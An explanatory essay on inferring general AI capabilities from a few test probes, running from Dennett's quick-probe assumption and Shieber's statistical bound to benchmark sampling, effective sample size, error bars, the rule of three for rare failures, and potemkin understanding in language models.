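# Judging what an AI system can do in general from a few tests

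## Quick probes: from Dennett's argument to today's AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Companies evaluate their models before releasing them, governments use evaluations to look for dangers, and researchers use them to compare systems. Every such test covers only a small part of the ability it is meant to measure. A tester can give a system five hundred programming problems, but working programmers keep meeting new ones, many of them in code that nobody has written yet. Anyone who concludes from the five hundred that the system "can program" is inferring what it would do on other problems from what it did on these.

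A *probe* here is one test question, task or trial run that a tester gives a system to learn about more than that task. The *quick-probe argument* is the inference from success on a few probes to a broad ability that nobody tested directly. The *task domain* is the whole set of tasks that the claim of broad ability covers, tested or not. The argument is much older than the systems people now apply it to, and its best-known defence comes from Dennett, who was writing about conversation.

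### Dennett's assumption

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed to replace the question whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would one day have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes of questioning. The attraction of the game is that it has a result. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, compares it to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement into one that nobody can dispute. (A net settles whether the ball went in. It does not settle whether the player is any good.)

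In Turing's imitation game, a machine is judged on five minutes of typed conversation. Turing assumed that nothing could win the game without being able to perform indefinitely many other clearly intelligent actions. The philosopher Dennett (2004) named this the *quick-probe assumption* in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985. He accepted that one could assemble a huge battery of intelligence tests, but thought it unnecessary because success on this one severe test would predict success on the others. A machine that won might still have no feeling for ballet and no grasp of quantum physics, but its intelligence would extend beyond the test.

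Dennett assumed only that success in the imitation game predicts further success. He didn't assume the same of failure, because a clever creature might lose the game for many reasons other than a lack of intelligence.

Most of the writing on Turing's game is about whether a machine that won it would really think. Dennett regretted that focus. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a short notice of his essay for an early AI mailing list, quotes his complaint that Turing had meant the game as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper" and that philosophers had responded by haggling over definitions. The quick-probe assumption does not depend on the dispute about thinking. Whether a system that does well on one set of tasks also does well on others is a factual question, and testing the system on those other tasks can settle it.

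### The test for a great city

Dennett explained the logic with the example of judging whether a city is great. A full survey of a city's life would take years, so he proposed a short test: a city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional athletic contest, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua* (pike dumplings in a crayfish sauce) for lunch.

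The items on the test, such as an orchestra and dumplings, are signs of a great city rather than what makes it great. An orchestra that plays on an ordinary Tuesday needs a hall, an audience and trained musicians, and a kitchen that has dumplings ready on any given day needs enough customers who want them. A city with all of these will almost always have much else that the visitor never checked. The day has to be random because a festival held once a year would be little evidence of the rest.

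Dennett then described how to cheat. If the chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, wanted the town to count as a great city, it could hire some ten basketball players, forty musicians and a cook who can make quenelles to order, and rent a cheap Rembrandt from a museum. Great Falls would pass the test without becoming any greater. Each item on the visitor's list would be genuine, but the town would still lack everything that normally comes with those items, because somebody knew the list and paid only for what was on it.

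Dennett remarked that he could not imagine why a town would go to the trouble of exploiting the loophole. That is a fair reply for cities, and it keeps the test usable despite the loophole. It is a much weaker reply when the candidate is a commercial product and a place on the list helps sell it.

### Why the inference looked safe

Two features of Turing's game protected it against the fate of Great Falls, and Dennett leaned on both of them.

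A judge could ask about anything, in any order, and could follow up an answer that sounded odd. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd to show how much knowledge a single question can test. In the sentence "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence," "they" refers to the group. If "feared" replaces "advocated," "they" refers to the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so to get both right, a reader has to know something about committees, demonstrators and what each of them is likely to want. A judge who can make up such questions at will can test any part of what the candidate knows.

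French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, took this further than Dennett had. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. One example is how well "Flugblogs" would do as the name of a breakfast cereal. People mostly agree that it would do badly, but few could say where they learned this. French concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous version of the Turing test unless it had experienced the world as humans do, and that the questions could even reveal whether its body differed from a human's. He wrote before there were systems trained on a large part of everything people have written, including these associations, so his conclusion now needs more caution. His point that a small question can test for a great deal it doesn't mention holds up better.

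A quick probe's other protection was that nobody had prepared for it. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with an examiner who asks a school's pupils about eighteenth-century France, prime numbers and Mozart's operas. They do excellently on all three, and he is about to approve the school when he learns that the principal had expected these questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. Their answers are still correct and show some ability, but they no longer give him grounds for calling the pupils well educated. By the same reasoning, if a machine built to hunt rats across a city turned out to be able to hold a convincing conversation, its passing the Turing test would mean far more than a pass by a machine designed for the test.

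Dennett's 1985 essay gives an example of a test without these protections. He questioned CYRUS, Janet Kolodner's computer model of the memory of Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state. CYRUS could answer questions about Vance's travels and meetings, including some that required a little inference, and a visitor who asked only such questions was impressed. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, the program could not answer yes or no, though it handled many related questions easily. He concluded that it is very hard to judge such a system's whole competence from a sample of its performance, and very hard to avoid judging it too generously.

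Dennett's essay can both defend quick probes and warn against them without contradiction, because the test comes in different versions. He defends it in what Firschein's summary calls its "unadulterated, unrestricted form" and warns against what he called cheapened versions, which the same summary reports him as finding everywhere. A judge who agrees to stay on one topic, or to ask only what the builders had in mind, removes the reason for trusting the result.

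For decades no machine came near to passing Turing's test, so no one could check assumptions about what else a machine that passed could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that judges at the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest modelled on Turing's game, easily identified the programs of the 1990s with questions that were not very subtle. As late as 2008, Epstein wrote in *Parsing the Turing Test* that by some measures conversational programs had made relatively little progress since ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s. Many systems now do very well on demanding tests, so people can compare their scores with what the systems do elsewhere.

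### What an evaluation consists of

The systems in question are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Nearly all are large language models or were developed from them. Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and use software tools.

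The usual test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, called *items*, with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, has 500 items. Each item contains a bug report for a piece of open-source software and the code as it stood when the bug was reported. The model has to change the code to fix the bug, and automatic checks then pass or fail the change. The *score* is the share of items that pass, so a model that fixes 350 of the 500 bugs scores 70 per cent. Such a benchmark differs from Turing's game in the two respects that mattered above. Its items do not change in response to the answers, and anyone can prepare for them once they are published.

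Testers run a model inside a *harness*, the software that gives it instructions and tools, keeps a memory of what it has done, and sets how many attempts it gets. In the example, one harness might let the model run the program and see the error before submitting a repair, while another makes it answer immediately. The same model can then earn two quite different scores, both accurate. Each score measures the model and harness together, so a report that omits the harness describes only part of what was tested. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a system's best results through better instructions, better tools, more attempts and sometimes extra training.

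Evaluators therefore need to distinguish *performance* from *capability*. Performance is what a system did on the items it got, under the conditions of the test, while capability is what it can do across a task domain with suitable prompts, tools and attempts. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, makes a similar distinction for conversation, between producing sensible replies on one occasion and having a general capacity to produce them whatever the judge asks. He also explains how a sample of answers can support a claim about that capacity, with a small and calculable chance of error, if the tester draws the questions at random from the whole domain.

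A model's test score can understate its capability because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke, or overstate it because the answers were in its training data. With people, the gap between performance and capability is often small enough to ignore. Shieber remarks that after an hour of conversation in perfect Italian with a man named Pietro, it would be silly to say he was only faking his fluency. But we can conclude so much from that hour partly because we know how people learn Italian and what else they can do once they speak it. AI systems often have a *jagged profile*, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human one, so what we know about people may not hold for them.

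In safety policy, a *capability threshold* is a level of ability that a developer describes in advance and at which it commits to adding safeguards or holding a system back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets one such threshold for cyberattacks at the point where a model would remove existing bottlenecks to carrying them out on a large scale. No benchmark tests for this directly, so someone has to decide which results, on which tasks, would show that a model has reached the threshold.

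### Three conclusions from short tests

People now draw three kinds of conclusion from tests of this sort. One is that a system is capable across a whole field. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, consist of small visual puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out from a few examples or, in the latest version, by experimenting. The puzzles matter only because a high score would indicate a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems. They play the same role as the dumplings in Dennett's great-city test.

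Another conclusion testers draw is that a system has a dangerous capability. Testers at companies and at public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute give models hacking exercises, in which the model must break into a purpose-built computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. If it succeeds often enough on the harder exercises, they infer that it could help someone break into real networks, which they do not let it attempt. The exercise is a *proxy task*, a safer or easier task used in place of the dangerous one, so the testers are generalizing from an artificial target to a real one as well as from a few tasks to many.

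The remaining conclusion is that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Inferring this from failed probes is called the *rule-out argument* here. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relied on it for some time when assessing the risk from biological and chemical weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it could no longer clearly rule out the level of risk that calls for its stricter safeguards, as it had for every earlier model, and it applied those safeguards as a precaution. Dennett's assumption does not support the rule-out argument, because he claimed only that success predicts success and explicitly declined to say the same of failure. The argument therefore needs another premise, most obviously that the testers tried hard enough and in the right ways to have found the capability if it was there.

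Inferring a broad ability from a few good results requires its own assumptions: that the items represent the domain, that nobody prepared the system for those particular items, and that whatever produced the right answers would keep producing them elsewhere. Each assumption was plausible for a human candidate questioned by a judge who could ask about anything, and that case gave Dennett's argument its force. Which premises are needed to draw each of the three conclusions from a few probes, and do they hold for the systems people are testing now?

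## What a sample of answers can prove, and under which conditions

No finite set of good answers logically proves a general ability. The philosopher Ned Block made this point against Turing's game in 1981. Monkeys at typewriters might, by astronomical luck, type an hour of sensible replies. Or a machine might store a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour and look each one up. Shieber accepts Block's logic but thinks it matters very little in practice. He argues that the chance of wrongly inferring a general capacity from a sample of answers shrinks so fast as the sample grows that a tester can make it as small as she likes. The calculation behind this holds only under certain conditions, which people who make the quick-probe argument usually take for granted.

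### A dartboard and a limit on luck

Shieber compares testing a system to throwing darts at a board that is black except for one red region of unknown size. The board stands for all the inputs the system could receive, the red region for those it would handle correctly, and each dart for a probe. Suppose the darts land uniformly at random and three quarters of them hit the red. Four darts would be weak evidence of the region's size, since three or more would hit the red nearly a third of the time even if it covered exactly half the board. With a hundred darts and 75 hits, it is very hard to believe that the red covers less than half.

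He then defines a general capacity as correct performance on more than a set fraction of all possible inputs, 50 per cent in his worked example. Because the definition covers inputs that nobody will ever try, it is a claim about capability rather than performance. It also allows mistakes, as it must, because people make them too.

Suppose the tester draws *k* probes at random and passes any system that gets more than 75 per cent of them right. A false positive is a system that passes but would handle less than half of the domain. A system exactly at the 50 per cent threshold should fail about *k*/2 of the probes, and it passes only if it fails fewer than *k*/4, half the expected number. The Chernoff bound, a standard result about sums of independent chance events, limits how often this can happen. The probability that a count falls short of its expected value μ by at least a fraction δ is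 less than e^(-μδ²/2). Here μ is *k*/2 and δ is 1/2, so the probability of a false positive is less than e^(-k/16).

The formula gives an upper limit on the chance of a false positive, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 probes and about 1 in 1.4 × 10^8 for 300. Shieber's paper gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 probes and says one would expect no false positives even after testing a population the size of humanity. By his own formula, the expected number could be as high as nearly 60 among eight billion candidates. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because an exact calculation for 300 probes puts the chance below 1 in 10^17. For 1,000 probes the formula gives about 1 in 10^27, as he states.

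These figures depend on the wide gap between the threshold and the pass mark. In general, the exponent is *k* times the square of that gap, divided by twice the share of failures the threshold allows. A tester who wants to show success on more than 80 per cent of the domain, with a pass mark of 90 per cent, needs 250 probes for the same 1 in 500. With a threshold of 99 per cent and a pass mark of 99.5 per cent, she needs 5,000. It therefore takes far fewer probes to show that a system usually succeeds than to show that it hardly ever fails.

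The bound limits the probability that a system lacking the capacity will pass, though Shieber sometimes describes it as the probability that a system that has passed lacks the capacity. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a tester screens 10,001 programs, only one of which has the capacity, with a test that passes 1 in 500 of the others. About 21 programs will pass, 20 of them by luck. A longer test soon removes the lucky ones, but the problem remains for anyone who runs a short test on many versions of a model and publishes the best score.

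Block's machine looks up stored replies and doesn't rely on luck, so Shieber answers it with a separate argument about storage. The space needed to store replies to a fixed list of questions grows in proportion to the length of the list, but the space needed to cover a fixed share of all possible conversations grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous figure. English carries roughly one bit per character, so conversations of about 670 characters (140 words, or less than a minute of talk) have more possible versions than the universe could store. A system that could handle half of all such conversations would therefore have to do something other than look them up.

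This rules out a machine that has memorized the whole domain, but not one that has memorized the test, because 500 published items and their answers take little storage. Any conclusion about the domain therefore depends on whether the sample represents it.

### The premises behind the calculation

The bound holds if the task domain is defined, the tester draws probes from it uniformly at random, each draw is independent of the others, and the system doesn't know the probes beforehand.

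A tester has to specify a domain before she can draw from it at random, and this is difficult. Shieber describes the space of all sequences of verbal stimuli as "perhaps infinite". A uniform draw from an infinite list is impossible, and if the tester limits the length, nearly all the strings of letters she draws will be gibberish. She has to decide which inputs count and how much weight to give them. Suppose a system repairs 95 per cent of small software bugs and 20 per cent of large ones. If nine bugs in ten are small, it repairs 87.5 per cent of all bugs. If the tester gives small and large bugs equal weight, perhaps because the large ones take up more of a programmer's week, its score is 57.5 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, whether the system has the capacity depends on the weighting, and further testing can't settle which weighting is right.

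Few benchmark builders choose their tasks at random. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used random sampling from a defined set of tasks for any of their items, and 7.0 per cent used it for all of them. Builders took all their items from readily available datasets in 12.3 per cent of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0 per cent. As an example of what can go wrong, the paper cites AIME, an American mathematics contest whose setters keep the arithmetic easy because contestants can't use calculators. A model's score on AIME problems therefore wouldn't predict its performance on similar problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

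More than half of the benchmarks (55.2 per cent) used targeted sampling at least in part, meaning that the builders defined a space of tasks and deliberately picked items to cover it. This is reasonable, and with a small number of items it may cover the space better than random sampling would. But Shieber's bound assumes random draws. When the items are picked by judgement, the case for generalizing from them depends on how good that judgement is, and the bound can't give a probability of error.

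Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, arrive at much the same premises from the theory of machine learning. They hold that a score generalizes if the items are independent of the model, are drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. They add that nobody can directly test whether the items are such draws. Their main case is ImageNet, a benchmark that tests whether a model can name what a photograph shows. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by imitating the original collection procedure, and models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it. Recht's group attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were assembled. They did not think it came from researchers tuning their models to the old photographs for years, because it was smaller for the newer and more accurate models.

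The ranking of the models stayed the same on the new photographs, so people could have relied on the old test to compare models, though not to predict how often a model would be right. The quick-probe argument usually depends on how often a system is right, because a claim that a system "can program" or "can recognize objects" is about how well it does. Such a claim could be false even of the best system available.

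Even a perfect random sample supports only a conclusion about more items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka require further evidence to generalize from one benchmark to others, and again to draw conclusions about the ability the benchmark is supposed to represent. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) similarly argues that the statistical conditions are the only ones well known in research on language models, and that they don't establish whether the chosen tasks and the definition of an error have any theoretical justification.

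Test results can depend on each other in surprising ways. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. The judges have an excellent conversation with each other, but even together they learn nothing about the program. Two results from a shared source may therefore provide less evidence than one independent result.

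A good judge in Turing's game also breaks the independence premise, because her follow-up questions depend on the answers she has had. Shieber notes that such questioning can, in theory, make errors far rarer than his bound allows. He doesn't mention that, because the judge looks for weaknesses, the share of her questions that the system answers well no longer estimates the share it would answer well across the domain. Random questions measure how often a system fails, although a persistent judge is better at finding out whether it fails anywhere.

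### Why a transcript convinces nobody else

The secrecy premise comes from the branch of computer science from which Shieber took his title. In an *interactive proof*, one party convinces another of something by answering questions that the other has chosen at random. In his example, a prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures. The verifier can't check this herself because the computation would take too long, so she secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles the labels on its points, and asks the prover which network she started from. If the structures differ, the prover can tell which one it was. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of answering correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

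The prover's answers are evidence only because the prover did not know what the verifier picked. A written record of the ten rounds convinces the verifier but should not convince anyone else, because she knew every correct answer and could have written the whole record alone.

In what Shieber calls a *cooked demo*, the person questioning a machine keeps to a line of conversation that she knows the program can handle. The participants know that the exchange proves nothing, but an onlooker sees fluent answers to apparently free questions and can't tell that the questions were chosen to suit the program. Shieber says the only way to know that a demonstration hasn't been cooked is to ask the questions oneself.

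A reviewer objected that this would count equally against scientific papers, since readers seldom repeat the experiments. Shieber agreed, and replied that readers trust published results because incorrect ones fail to replicate and invented ones are occasionally discovered. That is a reason to trust a published benchmark score only if somebody outside the company can repeat the test with questions the developer hasn't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, announced that it would test models on datasets that developers cannot access. Researchers and other experts may contribute the datasets. Restricting access keeps the questions secret, but it doesn't make them a random sample of anything, since they will cover whatever the contributors chose to send.

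### When a thousand items count as twenty

Benchmark questions often come in related groups. A reading test has several questions about the same passage, and a programming test may take many bugs from one piece of software. A system that answers one question in a group correctly is more likely to answer the next one correctly, so the second question adds less information than one drawn independently would.

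Survey statisticians have long corrected for correlation between observations in the same group. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the correction as the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(m - 1), where *m* is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would estimate the average just as precisely.

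Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 from each of ten task families, and the correlation within a family is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 99, or 50.5, so the 1,000 items give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding more items to the same ten families can't raise this effective number above 20, because it can't exceed the number of families divided by the correlation. Spreading the same 1,000 items over 500 families of two would raise it to about 667.

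With 20 items instead of 1,000, the maximum chance of a false positive under Shieber's formula rises from 1 in 10^27 to 29 per cent. The formula is very loose for so few items, and the real chance is nearer 1 in 100, but that is still far higher than with 1,000 items.

A correlation of 0.5 is well above the range of 0 to 0.20 that the same educational guide reports for most correlations within groups of students. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that benchmark items can also be more alike than that range suggests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, computed the *standard error*, the usual measure of how far a score might stray by chance, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, once as if all the questions were independent and once with a correction for groups. The questions in DROP and RACE-H are about passages of text, and MGSM gives each mathematics problem in several languages.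 The last column below roughly converts his ratios into effective sample sizes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Corrected error ÷ uncorrected error | Roughly equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

For DROP, the ratio implies a correlation of about 0.5 between questions on the same passage. RACE-H has slightly more than a third as many questions as DROP, but by this estimate it provides nearly three times as many independent observations of its own domain.

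An average can also hide where the failures are. In the illustration with ten families, one system might complete every task in nine families and fail every task in the tenth, while another fails ten tasks in each family. Both score 90 per cent, but someone whose work all falls within the tenth family would find the first system useless and the second fairly good. The two systems are equal under Shieber's definition, which considers only the fraction of inputs that a system handles. To learn how a system performs in each family, the tester needs enough probes in each.

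It is worse when a test leaves out whole families of tasks. Suppose a domain contains 100 equally large families, and a system fails everything in ten of them and passes everything else. If the test builders pick ten families at random and write 100 items for each, there is about a one in three chance that they miss all ten bad families. The system then gets all 1,000 items right, even though it fails a tenth of the tasks in the domain. If the builders had drawn 1,000 items independently from the whole domain, the chance of a perfect score would have been negligible.

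### Error bars in current evaluations

Miller proposed that evaluators treat a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and report how far the score might be from the average over that population. For independent items that a model either passes or fails, the standard error is the square root of *s*(1 - *s*)/*n*, where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of items. A model that fixes 350 of 500 bugs scores 70 per cent with a standard error of about 2 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 66 to 74. Two models three points apart on such a test may well be equally good. Miller shows that comparing them question by question reduces the uncertainty, because models tend to fail the same questions.

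Running the same questions again helps only up to a point. Language models produce text partly at random, so a model may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Repeated runs average out that noise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about whether other questions would have been harder. In Miller's worked example, where the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times reduces the variance by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

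*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes two measures that people often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, which is what a quick-probe argument always concerns. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes an analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they account for chance in which questions were selected, and some pairs of models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

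The same analysis separates inconsistency on a single question from variation between questions. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of questions about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, they tended to get a given question either consistently right or consistently wrong. Their answers to the same logic question varied more, while their accuracy differed less from one question to another. Asking again and comparing the answers may therefore help on the logic questions, but would help less on the table problems, where the models mostly repeat the same mistake.

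METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses more of these statistical methods than most. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task at which the model succeeds half the time. In a March account of its statistical model, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with one to 20 tasks. Models typically attempt each task eight times. Tasks from larger families get less weight, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times. To get an interval for the horizon, METR resamples families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. It also checks its fitted curves by predicting results for a whole family that it left out, because near-copies of a task in the fitted data would make the prediction too easy.

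The resulting intervals are wide. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the March account, METR considers the choice of tasks a more important source of uncertainty than any choice of statistical method. Leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR warns on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present suite.

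Most published benchmarks offer much less. Of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues, 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Tools have appeared since then. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for calculating corrected errors from evaluation results. According to its documentation, every method in it is decades old. Other researchers model the layers of an evaluation directly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts Miller's approach, which corrects the error of an average, with HiBayES, a framework that estimates each layer and uses results from other groups to improve the estimate for a group with few results. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise of repeated attempts from real differences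 between tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes sampling more where results vary and stopping early where they don't, because a model with uneven abilities may need two trials on one task and many more on another.

All of these methods treat the items as a sample from some population. An error bar therefore accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for any mistake about which population they came from.

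### Three hundred trials without a failure

Testers often want to know about rare failures, and the most encouraging result is to find none. Medical statisticians interpret such a result with the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*.

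The rule follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 - p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost -3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty.

A system can pass 300 trials without a failure and still have a failure rate of 1 per cent. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

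| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials show no failure | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

To lower the upper limit to one expected failure in a million uses, the tester would need three million trials without a failure, which is impractical when each trial takes an agent several hours.

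Drug regulators face the same problem, because a trial with a few hundred patients will usually miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 300 trials are split evenly among ten task families, the limit for any one family is about 10 per cent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking first how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. If a tester's automatic checks miss half of the failures, 300 clean trials are much weaker evidence than they would be if the checks caught every failure.

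The rule also depends on the same premises as Shieber's bound. If the 300 trials are ten tasks run 30 times each, they provide good evidence about those ten tasks but very little about any other. METR applies this point to its own work in the January note. To measure the length of task at which a model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, but its whole suite has roughly 230. METR warns that without that diversity, the sample could lack the type of task that makes the system fail in actual use. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes in their design and scoring. If 2 per cent of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and METR would estimate its 99 per cent time horizon as zero.

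## Why a few questions are enough for people and may not be for language models

A random sample of answers supports conclusions only about more questions of the same kind, but teachers routinely conclude much more from a few answers. If a pupil can say what a haiku is and write one on request, her teacher concludes that she understands haikus. He then expects her to recognize one in a magazine, repair one with a missing line and see why a limerick isn't one. He hasn't drawn these tasks at random and may never set most of them, but the inference works well enough for schools and universities to depend on it.

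*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables rather than seven will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a single poem reveals it. A good exam consists of questions that catch the usual misunderstandings. If language models misunderstand in other ways, an exam written for people may miss their errors. A model could then do very well on the exam and still lack the ability that a person with the same marks would have.

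### Keystone sets

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this idea. They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant text *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0). For haikus, the relevant texts include every poem that someone might offer as a haiku and every sentence that someone might offer as a definition. One such function, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can hold, so that every member of *H* except *c* is a possible human misunderstanding. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them must be *c*. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore understand the concept.

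Suppose that people held only the four beliefs in this table.

| Belief about haikus | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 6-5-6 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | No |
| Three lines with 17 syllables in all | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes |

These two questions form a keystone set because only someone with the correct belief says yes to the 5-7-5 poem and no to the 6-5-6 poem. Neither question is enough alone, because people who accept any three lines also get the 5-7-5 poem right, and people who believe in 5-8-5 also get the 6-5-6 poem right.

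Suppose a language model applies the 5-7-5 rule but counts "walked" and similar words as two syllables. If neither poem contains such a word, the model answers both questions correctly, but it will reject genuine haikus that do contain one. The model has *potemkin understanding*, meaning that its interpretation agrees with the correct one on a keystone set for people but differs elsewhere. Each text that the model gets wrong is a *potemkin*, named after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. Unlike the trick in Dennett's Great Falls, potemkin understanding can arise even if nobody has seen the questions or means to deceive anyone.

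### Models need not err as people do

Mancoridis and colleagues show formally that keystone sets for people are valid tests of language models *if* models can hold exactly the interpretations that people can. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that such tests are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, but this doesn't follow. A set of questions works for any group in which every wrong interpretation leads to at least one wrong answer on those questions. Models could make fewer kinds of mistake than people, or entirely different kinds, and still meet that condition.

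In the haiku illustration, if models made only the mistake about "walked," one genuine haiku containing the word would be enough to test them. The two questions that work for people would not catch that mistake. A few questions can therefore be enough for a language model, as long as they are keystones for the errors it makes.

Such probes are hard to find. Teachers know the usual human misunderstandings because they have marked the work of generations of pupils. Testers have studied language models for only a few years, and the errors may change from one model to the next. There may also be no short list of errors to find. In an extreme case, a system could be wrong about only one poem out of a million, and it could be any of them. The keystone set would then have to include all million poems, because a tester who left one out would pass a system that gets only that poem wrong.

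A sensible tester would be willing to pass that system, even though the definition of a keystone set requires complete agreement with the correct interpretation, which is more than most people achieve. A tester who only wants to know whether a system is usually right about poems can test it on randomly chosen poems, and doesn't need a theory of its errors. But Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a good result is sure to carry over to other kinds of task only if the model has no potemkins.

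### Correct definitions, wrong uses

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts, because a correct definition would normally convince people that someone understands a concept. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent of them correct.

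Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three tasks: classifying examples as genuine or not, generating an example that met extra conditions, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out," it supplied the word "soft." It then said, when asked, that the two words don't rhyme.

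The *potemkin rate* is the share of such tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The researchers doubled the rate for classification, where guessing is right half the time, so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Share of answers that were wrong | Lowest and highest rate for a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
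| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
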